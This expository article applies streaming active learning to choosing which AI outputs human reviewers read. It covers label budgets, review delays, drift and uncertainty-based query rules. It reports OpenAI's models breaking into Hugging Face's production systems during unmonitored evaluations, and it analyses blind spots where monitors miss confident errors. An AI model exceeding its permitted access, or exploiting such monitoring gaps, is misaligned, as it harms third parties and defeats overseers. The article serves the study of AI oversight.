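# Active learning with late labels and changing data as a model for choosing which AI outputs people should review

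## Why only some AI outputs are reviewed, and why the reviews come late

Active learning is the part of machine learning that studies how to choose which examples people should label when they cannot label all of them. In its streaming form, the examples arrive one after another, and a rule has to decide whether to request a label for each one as it arrives or shortly afterwards. In a harder version, the label comes back days or weeks after the request, and by then the data may have changed. Companies that run AI systems have a similar problem. Their systems produce far more than anyone can read, so reviewers look at a small share, and by the time their judgements arrive, users are already asking other things or a newer model is answering them. Streaming active learning could help choose what reviewers read, but some of its assumptions look much safer for a stream of card payments than for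 the output of a chatbot.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on how it monitors its internal coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software over many steps. A trajectory is the record of what the agent read, how it reasoned and which commands it ran during one piece of work. A second language model, called a monitor, scores trajectories for signs of misalignment (behaviour the developers did not intend), and people review some of what it flags. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. No real conversation reached the top severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security staff. Many of these conversations came from red-teaming, in which employees deliberately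 provoke bad behaviour.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, put the share of trajectories that went to people between 0.001% and 0.01%. According to the report, OpenAI's monitor reads a conversation within about 30 minutes of its end. Human review can also start quickly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reading three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The set-up has grown since March. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four automated layers before any human response.

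*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that none of this lets an outsider judge how well the pipeline works. ("Offline" means that the check happens after the agent has acted.) OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged on their own, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only blatant cases. Anthropic is the only other company GovAI knows of that has published on the subject. It tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. It reports how often the monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person.

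GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish four numbers: the fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends that the synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, because otherwise the catch rates are weak evidence of how well the pipeline catches real attacks.

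An incident at OpenAI supports the request for coverage by type of deployment. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company's monitors did not run on certain cybersecurity evaluations. During those evaluations, OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

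The 1,000 alerts are also limited to what the monitor caught, so they provide no information about the trajectories that nobody opened. Researchers call this selective feedback, meaning that a company learns whether an output was correct only if it sent that output to review. Lenders have long had the same problem, because a bank finds out who repays only among the applicants it accepted. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives both lending and medical screening as examples.

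### The vocabulary of streams

Six terms recur in the research on data streams. Card fraud supplies an example of each.

- A *stream* is a sequence of items that arrive over time. Example: payments reaching a bank.
- A *label* is the correct answer for one item. Example: this payment was fraud.
- A *query* is a request for the label of one item, and a *query strategy* is the rule that decides which requests to make. Example: the bank asks an investigator about any payment its model is unsure of.
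- A *label budget* is the share of items that people may label. Example: investigators have time for 2% of payments.
- *Verification latency*, or label delay, is the time between a query and the arrival of its label. Example: the bank confirms a fraud weeks after the payment, once it has settled the customer's dispute.
- *Concept drift* is change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels. Example: thieves give up stolen cards and set up fake online shops.

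*Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023) compares the streaming setting to the secretary problem, in which a manager must accept or reject each applicant right after the interview, without having seen the rest. It also describes a less strict variant, in which the rule collects a fixed chunk of the stream and then picks the best few items in it. Review of AI outputs can often use this variant, because a company that keeps logs can wait until the evening and choose from everything its system produced that day.

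A budget limits the total number of labels but need not fix when they are used. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), a method for models that keep adapting after deployment, allows at most $\lfloor rT \rfloor$ labels over a stream of $T$ batches, given a ratio $r$, and no more than one per batch. For $r = 0.02$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the limit is 20 labels. A rule could use them all on the first 20 batches or save most of them for a crisis.

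Authors disagree about when latency starts. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) measures it from the arrival of the item, so that $V(x_k, y_k) = T(y_k) - T(x_k)$, and assigns infinite latency to an item that never receives a label. Measuring from the query gives the same figure if the query is sent as soon as the item arrives. A more serious problem is that the wait varies between items and is not known in advance. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) makes this point and adds that a label may already be wrong when it arrives.

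Only some kinds of drift can make a label outdated before it arrives. The joint distribution factors as $P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and either factor can change. If only the mix of inputs $P(X)$ changes, as when there are more foreign payments in August, old labels stay correct. If $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, a payment that would have been innocent last month can now count as fraud. This is called *real drift*. Prati and de Faria use "concept drift" only for real drift, which matters when comparing their results with other work.

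### A worked example

Suppose a company's AI assistant gives 10,000 answers a day. Reviewers read 200 of them, a label budget of 2%, and each verdict arrives five days after the answer.

By the time the verdict on a Monday answer arrives on Saturday, the assistant has served 50,000 newer answers, and another 1,000 reviews are outstanding, 200 for each of the five days. The rule that picks Saturday's 200 answers therefore can't use the results of the last 1,000 picks. If the rule has been picking the wrong sort of answer, it will have done so for five days before the first verdict reveals the mistake.

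The five-day delay is realistic, though real delays are less regular. Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collect. The 2% review rate is generous. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million. People read about 50 of them, or 0.0001% at most. At that rate, the company in the example would review one answer every hundred days. At the rates implied by OpenAI's figures, it would review between one answer a day and one every ten days. The comparison is rough because an agent's transcript is usually larger than a chatbot's answer, but a method that needs hundreds of verdicts a day will be of little use in pipelines like these.

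### What changes while the reviewers are reading

In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) list changing users, policies and environments among the causes of drift in long-running services. For an AI assistant, it helps to separate changes in what users ask, in the model that answers, and in the standard that reviewers apply, because each makes old verdicts less reliable in a different way.

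A change in what users ask can raise the overall error rate even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose the assistant gets 20% of tax questions wrong and 4% of everything else, and tax questions go from 5% of traffic to 30% as the filing deadline nears. The overall error rate then rises from 4.8% to 8.8%, although the assistant is as accurate as before on both kinds of question. Last week's verdicts are still individually correct, but their proportions no longer match the traffic, which reweighting can fix.

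A new model version does more harm. If one goes live on the morning of day 10, all the verdicts that arrive before day 15 concern the old version, including those from the 1,000 reviews outstanding at the switch. The new version will give 50,000 answers before any of them receives a verdict. *DT-GOL* (2026), a method for learning with delayed labels, uses the term "blind adaptation zone" for the period when a new concept has begun but its labels have not arrived.

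The standard for judging answers can also change. The company might decide that any answer about the dose of a medicine must tell the user to check with a pharmacist. An answer without that advice that passed under the old rule would now fail. Reweighting can't correct the old verdicts on such answers, so someone has to read the answers again, or at least work out which ones the new rule affects.

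A changed standard is clearly real drift, but whether a new version is real drift depends on how the item is defined. If the item is a question together with its answer, a new version changes the mix of items but not the verdict on any given pair, so it isn't real drift. If the item is the question alone, it is real drift, because the same question now gets a different verdict. The definition matters in practice because a monitor that uses both question and answer has some chance of working on the new version, while a list of questions the old version got wrong may suddenly become useless.

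### Who or what is learning?

With the changes sorted out, most of the vocabulary carries over from streams to output review without trouble.

| Streaming active learning | Review of AI outputs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One output of the deployed system | 10,000 answers a day |
| Label | A reviewer's verdict | Acceptable or not |
| Query | Sending an output to a reviewer | 200 a day |
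| Label budget | Share of outputs that reviewers can read | 2% |
| Verification latency | Wait for the verdict | 5 days |
| Concept drift | Change in questions, model version or standard | New version on day 10 |
| Learner | The deployed model, the monitor, or an estimate of the error rate | Not settled |

The mapping becomes ambiguous in the last row. In most of the work that Cacciarelli and Kulahci survey, a single model makes the predictions, supplies the uncertainty estimates used to choose queries, and learns from the labels, whereas output review separates these roles.

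Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose for a medicine, the monitor scores the answer as harmless, and a reviewer catches the error. The reviewer's verdict is a training example for the deployed model, though it may have to wait for the next round of training. It also shows that the monitor missed an error, which is a reason to retrain the monitor or lower its threshold. The verdict also adds one failure to the count used to estimate the error rate, but the company can use it properly only if it knows the answer's selection probability, meaning the chance it had of being sent for review. Prati and de Faria are interested in something like this last use, since they use labels to measure a model without changing it.

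The meaning of "uncertainty" depends on the learner. For a classifier, it can be a score such as one minus the probability the classifier gives to its most likely class. For a monitor, the uncertain answers are those that score close to its threshold. For an estimate of the error rate, uncertainty is the standard error, which is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 answers drawn at random and a true error rate of 5%. Each meaning leads to a different choice of 200 answers to review. Reviewing the answers closest to the monitor's threshold might be a good way to improve the monitor, but it would be a very poor way to estimate how often the assistant is wrong. Anyone who proposes to "review the uncertain outputs" therefore needs to say first whether the reviews are meant to teach a model, catch errors or measure them.

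### Five premises

Streaming active learning has rules for using a small label budget on a changing stream of data whose labels come late. Output review also has a small budget, a changing stream and late verdicts, so one can argue that the same rules should work there. That argument depends on at least the following assumptions.

1. *A verdict's value lies in what it teaches.* Active learning looks for the labels that will most improve a model. But a review can be worth having on the spot. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed, the point of a quick review was to stop a misbehaving agent, whether or not any model learned from the case.

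2. *Uncertainty shows where verdicts teach most.* Querying the items a model is least confident about is one family of strategies among several; others look for disagreement between models, or for items unlike those already labelled. Confident mistakes slip past an uncertainty rule by construction. Drift is a further difficulty, since it can alter the scale of the scores, as Cacciarelli and Kulahci warn, and a score of 0.4 may then mean one thing before a new version and another after it.

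3. *Delay is set from outside.* A bank cannot do much about how long customers take to dispute a charge. A company can hire reviewers and decide which cases go to the front of the queue. Anthropic's reviews come within a few days during early deployments, against a week at other times, which suggests that the delay responds to priorities.

4. *Drift can be noticed or bounded.* Here the sources pull in different directions. When labels come very late, according to *DT-GOL*, drift detectors fail to detect the change and methods that adapt continuously lose their guidance. Lamaakal and colleagues are more hopeful, and compute an upper limit on the current error rate from a few labels drawn at random from a recent window. Output review does have one advantage over most streams: the company knows the date on which it changed the model.

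5. *The reviewer is right.* The usual name for the source of labels in active learning is an "oracle", which rather assumes the point. For the people behind AI monitors there is little public evidence either way. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of them. Anthropic has said that it did not evaluate its human-review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The premise also bears on the one about uncertainty, because the answers that confuse a model may well be the ones that confuse people, in which case a rule that hunts for uncertain answers will collect the least reliable verdicts.

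## Choosing labels by uncertainty within a budget

Uncertainty sampling is the simplest and most common query strategy. A classifier, a model that sorts items into classes, gives each new item a probability for every class. A formula turns those probabilities into an uncertainty score, and people label the items that score highest. The reasoning is that a label on an easy item will probably confirm what the classifier already predicts, whereas a label on a borderline item could change how it treats similar items later. On a stream, the system also has to use each score to decide whether to request a label before later items arrive.

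### Least confidence, margin and entropy

*Active Learning* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, gives three common scores. Here, $p_1$ is the highest class probability and $p_2$ is the second highest.

- *Least confidence* is $1 - p_1$.
- *Margin* is $p_1 - p_2$. Here a small number means high uncertainty.
- *Entropy* is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is largest when all classes are equally likely.

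Suppose a monitor sorts an assistant's answers into acceptable, incomplete and wrong, and gives these probabilities, in that order, to two answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | |
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| Margin | 0.01 | 0.15 | A |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.07 | 1.54 | B |

The monitor gives answer A about equal chances of being "acceptable" or "incomplete", and almost no chance of being "wrong". It rates answer B as most likely "acceptable", but with a 25% chance of being "wrong". A company that mainly worries about wrong answers should review B, but a margin rule would pick A. With only two classes, this disagreement disappears because all three scores depend only on $p_1$ and rank items in the same order.

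### Committees, density and expected gain

These scores use one model's probabilities for one item. Query by committee trains several models and requests labels where their predictions disagree. If five models each give an answer a 50% chance of being wrong, they are all uncertain, but their predictions agree. If three models give it a 5% chance of being wrong and two give it a 95% chance, their predictions disagree strongly, although no single model is uncertain enough for the answer to be chosen on that basis. *Streaming Active Learning for Regression Problems Using Regression via Classification* (2023) calls committees a powerful baseline for choosing from a fixed pool and notes good results on streams as well. This method requires running several models on every item.

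Density weighting takes into account how common an item is. Ienco, Pfahringer and Žliobaitė (2014), in *High density-focused uncertainty sampling for active learning over evolving stream data*, give the example of a news stream with many stories about Ukraine and very few about research in Antarctica. A classifier may be less certain about Antarctica, but a label there improves few future predictions. Their method, DBALStream, keeps a window of recent items and counts how many of them are closer to the new item than to any neighbour found so far. If the count is zero, the method requests no label, however uncertain the item is. They acknowledge that this depends on density not changing suddenly. A new kind of misuse would probably begin as a handful of odd outputs, which the density test would exclude from review.

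Probabilistic active learning estimates directly how much one more label would improve accuracy. Krempl, Kottke and Spiliopoulou (2014), in *Probabilistic Active Learning*, describe the neighbourhood of an item by two numbers: $n$, the labels already collected there, and $\hat p$, the share of them that are positive. The true share of positives, $p$, is unknown, so they give it a Beta distribution with parameters $n\hat p + 1$ and $n(1-\hat p) + 1$. It is flat when there are no labels and narrows as labels come in. The expected gain is

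$$\text{pgain}(n, \hat p) = \mathbb{E}_p\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[\text{acc}_p\!\left(\frac{n\hat p + y}{n+1}\right) - \text{acc}_p(\hat p)\right],$$

where $y$ is the next label (1 with probability $p$, otherwise 0) and $\text{acc}_p(q)$ is the accuracy of predicting the majority class when the observed share is $q$ and the true share is $p$. The method multiplies this gain by the density of the neighbourhood and picks the item with the highest product.

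An uncertainty score is at its maximum in every neighbourhood whose labels are evenly split, however many labels there are. The expected gain in such a neighbourhood with $n$ labels is $1/(2(n+3))$, which is 16.7 percentage points with no labels, 10 with two and 2.2 with twenty. Unlike uncertainty sampling, probabilistic active learning therefore gives lower priority to a neighbourhood that stays split after many labels.

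Krempl and colleagues also object that uncertainty scores treat a neighbourhood with one positive label as certain, even though that label could be due to chance. Their formula only partly solves this because it looks just one label ahead. After a single positive label, the next label can at most produce a tie, so the expected gain is again zero if labels count as whole numbers. The method instead counts nearby labels as fractions that shrink with distance, which reduces the problem. Krempl and colleagues tested it on two synthetic and six real data sets, with 40 labels per run and 100 random splits of each data set. It performed at least as well as uncertainty sampling and a much slower method that estimates the error left after each possible label. The tests used fixed pools of data, so they did not measure how the method handles drift.

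### Why a fixed threshold fails

The obvious way to use a score on a stream is to set a threshold in advance and request a label whenever the score passes it. Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe this as the traditional framework, but choosing the threshold is difficult.

scikit-activeml's *Source code for skactiveml.stream.budgetmanager._estimated_budget_zliobaite*, a file in an open-source Python library, derives it from the budget. With $C$ classes and a budget $b$, the rule requests a label when the highest class probability is at most

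$$\theta = \frac{1}{C} + b\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right).$$

For two classes and a budget of 2%, the threshold is 0.51. This would select 2% of items if the classifier's confidence were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, but it rarely is. The assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, and reviewers can check 200 of them. If only 0.1% of answers fall below 0.51, the rule selects 10 for review and leaves the other 190 reviews unused. If the classifier then becomes less confident and 10% of answers fall below 0.51, the rule has 1,000 candidates a day. If they arrive evenly, the day's budget runs out before 5 a.m.

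The case with few label requests is arguably more dangerous. As the classifier grows more confident, it requests fewer labels, so people are less likely to find out that its confidence has become misplaced.

### A threshold that moves

The variable uncertainty strategy in *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2011) adjusts its threshold automatically. It handles each item in three steps, given here as scikit-activeml implements them.

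1. Check recent spending. The rule keeps a running count $u_t = u_{t-1}\frac{w-1}{w} + a_t$, where $a_t$ is 1 if item $t$ got a label and 0 if it did not. Old labels fade from the count at a rate set by the memory $w$. If $u/w$ has reached the budget, the item passes without a label and the threshold stays put.
2. If there is budget left, compare the item's highest class probability with the threshold $\theta$, and request a label if it is lower.
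3. After a request, tighten the threshold by multiplying it by $1 - s$. If there was no request, relax it by multiplying by $1 + s$.

Ienco and colleagues use a simpler budget check, which divides the number of labels so far by the number of items so far. If a rule uses few labels one month, the unused ones carry over, and the rule could later use many in a short time.

Here is the variable strategy on ten items, with a budget of 20%, a memory of $w = 10$, a step of $s = 0.1$ and a starting threshold of 0.80. "Confidence" is the highest class probability, and the spending estimate is taken when each item arrives.

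| Item | Confidence | Spending estimate | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0% | 0.800 | No request |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.880 | Label |
| 3 | 0.85 | 10.0% | 0.792 | No request |
| 4 | 0.60 | 9.0% | 0.871 | Label |
| 5 | 0.75 | 18.1% | 0.784 | Label |
| 6 | 0.92 | 26.3% | 0.706 | Over budget |
| 7 | 0.55 | 23.7% | 0.706 | Over budget |
| 8 | 0.65 | 21.3% | 0.706 | Over budget |
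| 9 | 0.90 | 19.2% | 0.706 | No request |
| 10 | 0.78 | 17.2% | 0.776 | No request |

Item 7 is the most uncertain of the ten, but it arrives while the rule is over budget and gets no label. Item 5, with a confidence of 0.75, gets one because it arrives earlier. The rule also labels three items although the budget allows two, because it checks spending before a request and not after.

Settings used in practice are gentler. For example, scikit-activeml moves the threshold by 1% at a time and uses a memory of 100 items. But because the steps up and down are equal, the threshold can only settle where about half of the items tested fall below it and trigger label requests. It therefore ends up near the median confidence, however small the budget.

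With a budget of 2%, nearly all the rationing comes from the spending check. Each request raises the estimate from just under 2% to almost 3%, and it takes about 40 items to fall back. The rule then requests a label for the next answer that is less certain than the median. The result is closer to labelling every 42nd answer, with a mild preference for uncertain ones, although the strategy is meant to find the least certain items in a period. It also requests about 240 labels a day instead of 200. A memory of 10,000 items would keep labelling much closer to the budget, but the count starts at zero, so the rule would use its first 200 labels on roughly the first 400 answers.

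### Adding chance

The variable strategy rarely labels items the classifier is very confident about, whatever the budget. Zliobaite and colleagues offer two remedies that both use randomness.

The randomized strategy multiplies the threshold by a random number for each item, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\delta$. A large draw can raise the threshold enough for a confident item to be selected, and how often this happens depends heavily on $\delta$. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and there is budget left. With $\delta = 1$, the default in scikit-activeml, an answer with a confidence of 0.99 has a 46% chance of being selected and one with a confidence of 0.50 has a 67% chance, which is not far from labelling at random. With $\delta = 0.05$, the confident answer's chance falls to about 2%, and the uncertain one is almost certain to be selected.

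Split sends each item with probability $\nu$ to a random rule, which requests a label with probability $b$, and sends the rest to the variable strategy. Because the random rule ignores confidence, the labels it collects represent the whole stream, so a drift detector can use them. In theory, with $\nu = 0.1$ and the 2% budget, it should label 20 answers a day at random.

In scikit-activeml's implementation, the actual number of random labels is about one a day. The code checks spending before the split, so the random rule runs only when there is budget left. At a 2% budget, the variable strategy spends so quickly that there is budget left for only about one answer in 20. *Streaming Active Learning for Regression Problems* describes the same form of budget control for its version of Split. Anyone who wants 20 random labels a day should reserve 20 of the 200 reviews for them, so that the uncertainty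 rule can't use those reviews.

Exploration can be targeted instead of random. *Stream-Based Active Learning for Process Monitoring* (2024) concerns industrial processes that can be in control or in one of several faulty states. Its method requests labels for samples near the decision boundary and for samples that might reveal a state nobody has seen before. This should find new kinds of input faster than random sampling would. It helps less when the correct label for familiar inputs changes, because the inputs themselves look the same.

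### Evidence from drifting streams

The 2011 paper introduced two strategies for drift, and the group's follow-up, *Active learning with drifting streaming data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2014), developed three and added a theoretical framework. Both report experiments in which the strategies reacted well to changes anywhere in the data, including unexpected ones. The strategies address a weakness of ordinary uncertainty sampling. The group wrote in 2011 that it "will" miss changes away from the decision boundary, but softened this to "may" in 2014.

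Ienco and colleagues provide a detailed comparison with random labelling, although two of the three also worked on the 2014 strategies. They used four data sets:

- Electricity, with 45,312 records, where the task is to predict whether prices in New South Wales will rise or fall.
- Airlines, with 539,383 flights, where the task is to predict delays.
- Cover Type, with 581,012 patches of land, where the task is to name one of seven types of forest.
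- KDD99, with 148,517 records of network traffic, where the task is to spot anomalies.

Budgets ranged from 3% to 30%, and each result is an average over 30 runs. Every method began with labels for the first 500 items, and later labels arrived immediately.

DBALStream, which combines density with a randomized threshold, was the most accurate method on Airlines and KDD99. On Electricity, it led at budgets between 10% and 25%, but the randomized strategy was slightly ahead at smaller budgets. On Cover Type, all the methods, including random labelling, performed about equally at budgets up to 15%. When Ienco and colleagues shuffled Cover Type to remove the drift, DBALStream clearly beat its rivals at every budget except 5%, where it tied with the randomized strategy. They attribute the difference to the original order of the records, in which neighbouring patches of land follow one another.

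The comparison also produced a puzzle. DBALStream was generally more accurate with margin than with confidence as its score, and Ienco and colleagues conclude that the second most likely class carries extra information. But three of the four data sets have only two classes, where margin and confidence rank items identically. The likelier reason is the way the score interacts with the random threshold. Confidence in a two-class problem runs from 0.5 to 1 and margin from 0 to 1, so the same noise blurs margin less. With $\delta = 1$, the two answers that had chances of 46% and 67% under confidence would have chances of 41% and 84% under margin. (The paper's pseudocode gives the noise a mean of 0 instead of 1, which would make the threshold negative half the time and is probably a slip.)

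None of this is strong evidence about output review. The smallest budget tested was 3%, far above the share of outputs that people read at OpenAI or Anthropic. The 500 starting labels alone would take the reviewers in the worked example two and a half days. The labels also arrived without delay, and when labels arrive late, random labelling can do better than both the variable strategy and Split.

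### Ranking an item against recent ones

The balanced incremental quantile filter addresses the weakness shown by item 7. It compares each item with those just before it, so it does not depend on a threshold that gradually moves up and down. *Probabilistic Active Learning in Datastreams*, by Kottke, Krempl and Spiliopoulou, combines the filter with the expected-gain score, but it works with any score where higher means more useful. *Streaming Active Learning for Regression Problems* uses it for scores with no upper limit, where a threshold based on probabilities makes no sense.

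The filter keeps the last $w$ scores in sorted order and takes as its threshold the score at position $\lfloor w(1-b) \rfloor$, counting from zero. With 100 scores and a budget of 2%, that is position 98, so only the top two scores reach it. This alone could still overspend or underspend if scores trend upwards or downwards. The filter therefore shifts the threshold according to how far spending is from plan:

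$$\theta_{\text{bal}} = \theta - \frac{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}{w_{\text{tol}}}\,(b\,i - c),$$

where $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores in the window, $i$ is the number of items so far, $c$ is the number of labels requested so far, and $w_{\text{tol}}$ sets how strongly the filter reacts. The pseudocode of Kottke and colleagues has $b(i - c)$ in place of $b\,i - c$. That looks like a misprint, because $b(i-c)$ is never negative and so could never raise the threshold after overspending.

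scikit-activeml's *BalancedIncrementalQuantileFilter* uses $w = 100$ and $w_{\text{tol}} = 50$ by default. Suppose scores range from 0 to 0.5 and 1,000 items have passed, so that 20 labels are due. If the filter has requested only 15, it lowers the threshold by $0.5/50 \times 5 = 0.05$. If it has requested 25, it raises the threshold by the same amount.

On the ten items in the table, with one minus confidence as the score, a budget of 20% and $w_{\text{tol}} = 50$, the filter requests labels for items 1 and 7, which matches the budget. It chooses item 1 only because there are no earlier scores to compare it with, and item 7 because its score is higher than every earlier one. Because the filter relies on this score, it will reliably skip a badly mistaken output that the score ranks near the bottom.

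### A change far from the decision boundary

Suppose 3% of the assistant's answers, 300 a day, are about medicine doses. The monitor has seen many of them and rates them acceptable with 0.99 confidence. Then the company starts requiring these answers to mention a pharmacist. Most of the 300 now fail, but the monitor has not been updated for the new rule and still rates them acceptable with 0.99 confidence.

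Labels would help a great deal here, because a few labeled failures would show that the monitor is wrong about a whole class of answers. But uncertainty sampling won't select these answers for labeling. The questions and answers look the same as before, so the monitor's confidence doesn't drop, and under the variable strategy these answers stay above the threshold as long as the median confidence is below 0.99.

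Random labelling works best here. With 200 reviews a day, it would pick about six of the dose answers on the first day. The randomized strategy with $\delta = 1$ would pick five or six, since it is nearly random. A version of Split that reserved 20 of those reviews for random labels would find one about every 40 hours, while Split as coded in scikit-activeml would need about a month. A company that changes its own rules can send the affected answers directly to reviewers. It can't do that if it doesn't notice a change from outside, such as a drug regulator withdrawing a dose recommendation.

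### A confident error

Now suppose nothing has changed, but the monitor has always given a confidence of 0.98 to wrong answers that confuse two drugs with similar names. Selecting by uncertainty again leaves these answers unlabeled, and a drift detector can't find the problem either, because the error rate hasn't changed.

How much a label would help depends on whether the error is isolated or part of a pattern. If it is a single mistake and the monitor judges many similar answers correctly, one more label will hardly change the monitor, though catching the mistake might still matter to the patient. If the monitor is wrong about every answer that mentions the two drugs, the first few labels could be among the most useful of the year.

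Expected gain doesn't reliably distinguish these situations. If the neighbourhood already has six labels, all "acceptable", one contrary label leaves six out of seven and the prediction stays the same, so the formula gives an expected gain of zero. That estimate is fair if the six answers really were like the new one, but badly wrong if they were about other drugs and the monitor only classed them as similar. A committee of models could help if its members differ in how they handle the drug names, but models trained on the same data may well share the mistake and make the same wrong prediction.

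Random labelling finds confident errors in proportion to how common they are. If they make up 1% of answers, 200 random reviews a day will find about two of them daily. If they make up 0.01%, finding one will take 50 days on average.

### A question on which competent people disagree

Suppose the assistant often answers contested political questions, and reviewers have to say whether each answer is balanced. If half of the competent reviewers would say yes and half would say no, a well-trained monitor should give a probability of 0.5.

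Here the uncertainty score triggers frequent label requests indefinitely. The first few labels are useful because they show that reviewers disagree. After that, each new verdict mostly reflects which reviewer happened to give it. Krempl and colleagues criticise uncertainty sampling for repeatedly requesting labels in regions where the classifier can't improve. Their criticism concerns outcomes that no classifier could predict rather than disagreement between people, but a classifier that receives one verdict per item can't distinguish the two.

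Expected gain handles this case better, but it is slow to move labels to other topics because it also accounts for how common each topic is. Suppose contested political questions are 10% of traffic and a new topic with no labels is 1%. The new topic's expected gain is 16.7 points, or 0.17 after weighting by its share of traffic. The political questions still have a higher weighted gain after twenty labels, at 0.22, and the new topic overtakes them only once they have more than 27. Whether a committee of models keeps requesting labels for the political questions depends on how it measures disagreement. If each model casts a vote, models with probabilities near 0.5 split almost at random, so the committee keeps requesting labels. Comparing their probabilities instead shows no disagreement, since every model gives the same 0.5, and the committee doesn't select the question.

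## Choosing labels that will arrive late

The strategies described so far score an item by how much its label would add to the labels a classifier has today. If the label takes a week to arrive, some of today's labels will have expired by then and others will have come in, so the score can be badly wrong. In one set of tests, the strategy that did best with immediate labels did worst with late ones, and random selection beat it. Fairly simple changes to the scoring fix much of this problem, though they can't stop labels from going out of date.

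### How long labels take

Researchers distinguish three kinds of verification latency. With null latency, the label arrives before the next item, as most work on active learning assumes. With intermediate latency, it arrives after a finite wait, and with extreme latency it never arrives. A stream with a label budget usually combines intermediate and extreme latency. In the worked example, 200 of each day's 10,000 answers get a verdict after five days and the other 9,800 never get one.

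*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) also separates constant delays from random ones, whose distribution may change over time. For choosing labels, it matters more whether the wait depends on the item. If a factory sends every sample to the same laboratory by the same van, the wait is unrelated to what is in the sample. If an investigator takes longer over difficult cases, the first labels to come back are mostly for easy ones. The wait can also depend on the class. In *Active Learning in Data Stream with Intermediate Latency*, Parreira and Prati give the example of a bank that can check a suspicious card payment quickly by contacting the customer, but may need an analyst to go through documents when a payment that looked legitimate is disputed.

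Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the time between the first fraud on a card and the blocking of that card in a real fraud detection system. Only about 1% of the fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour, about 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. The delay on an alert ranged from minutes to days depending on its risk level, so in this system the delay depends on the item. These figures cover only cards that turned out to be fraudulent, so they don't show how long investigators take to clear a legitimate payment.

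New information can arrive while a label is pending. About 70% of the cards were used for at least three more payments within a day of the first fraud. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model that also used the later payments detected fraud better than one that used only earlier payments.

When the wait for a label depends on what the label is, the labels that arrive early are unrepresentative. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, simulated a stream in which half of the items were positive, and negative labels arrived six times as fast as positive ones on average. At the cut-off, 97% of the negative labels had arrived but only 45% of the positive ones. Positives therefore made up 32% of the labels that had arrived and 95% of those still missing. Methods that discarded the items without labels, or counted them all as negative, stopped improving at an error rate about 2.5 percentage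 points above the best achievable. Two methods that modelled the delay closed the gap, but the better one used the true delay distribution, which a company would have to estimate.

The same could happen with AI outputs. If reviewers pass good answers in two days and spend eight days on bad ones, the verdicts so far on the past week's answers will make the assistant look better than it is.

### Two errors in scoring

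Suppose a classifier learns from a sliding window of the last 500 items, one item arrives per step, labels take 200 steps to arrive, and the budget covers labels for 8% of items. When a new item arrives, the rule determines whether to request its label. If requests have been evenly spread, the 40 labels requested within the window fall into three groups.

| Age of the item | Labels requested | Now | When the new label arrives |
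|---|---|---|---|
| More than 300 steps | 16 | Known | Expired |
| 200 to 300 steps | 8 | Known | Known |
| Less than 200 steps | 16 | Outstanding | Known |

An ordinary strategy scores the new item using the 24 labels known now, which leads to two errors. First, it relies on 16 labels that will have left the window before the new label can be used. If the new item resembles one of those, its label looks redundant, even though the old label will soon need replacing. Second, it ignores the 16 outstanding labels, so it can overvalue a new item when the label for a very similar one is already on its way.

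Both errors grow with the delay. Once the delay reaches half the window (250 steps here), every label known now will have expired by the time the new one arrives. If the delay reaches the full window, labels expire before anyone can use them.

### Forgetting and Simulating

Forgetting and Simulating, a 2021 method developed within scikit-activeml, corrects each error separately. It works with any strategy that scores items, and it handles each new item in five steps.

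1. Work out when the item's label would arrive, and which items the sliding window would cover at that time.
2. Leave out the known labels that will have expired by then. This is the forgetting part, and in the case above it removes 16 of the 24 labels.
3. Find the requests whose labels will arrive in the meantime, and add a guess for each. This is the simulating part, and it adds 16 labels.
4. Train a temporary classifier on the remaining and guessed labels, and use it to score the new item.
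5. Pass the score to the usual budget rule, which decides whether to request the label.

The guesses affect only the choice of labels. The classifier that makes the actual predictions still learns from real labels alone.

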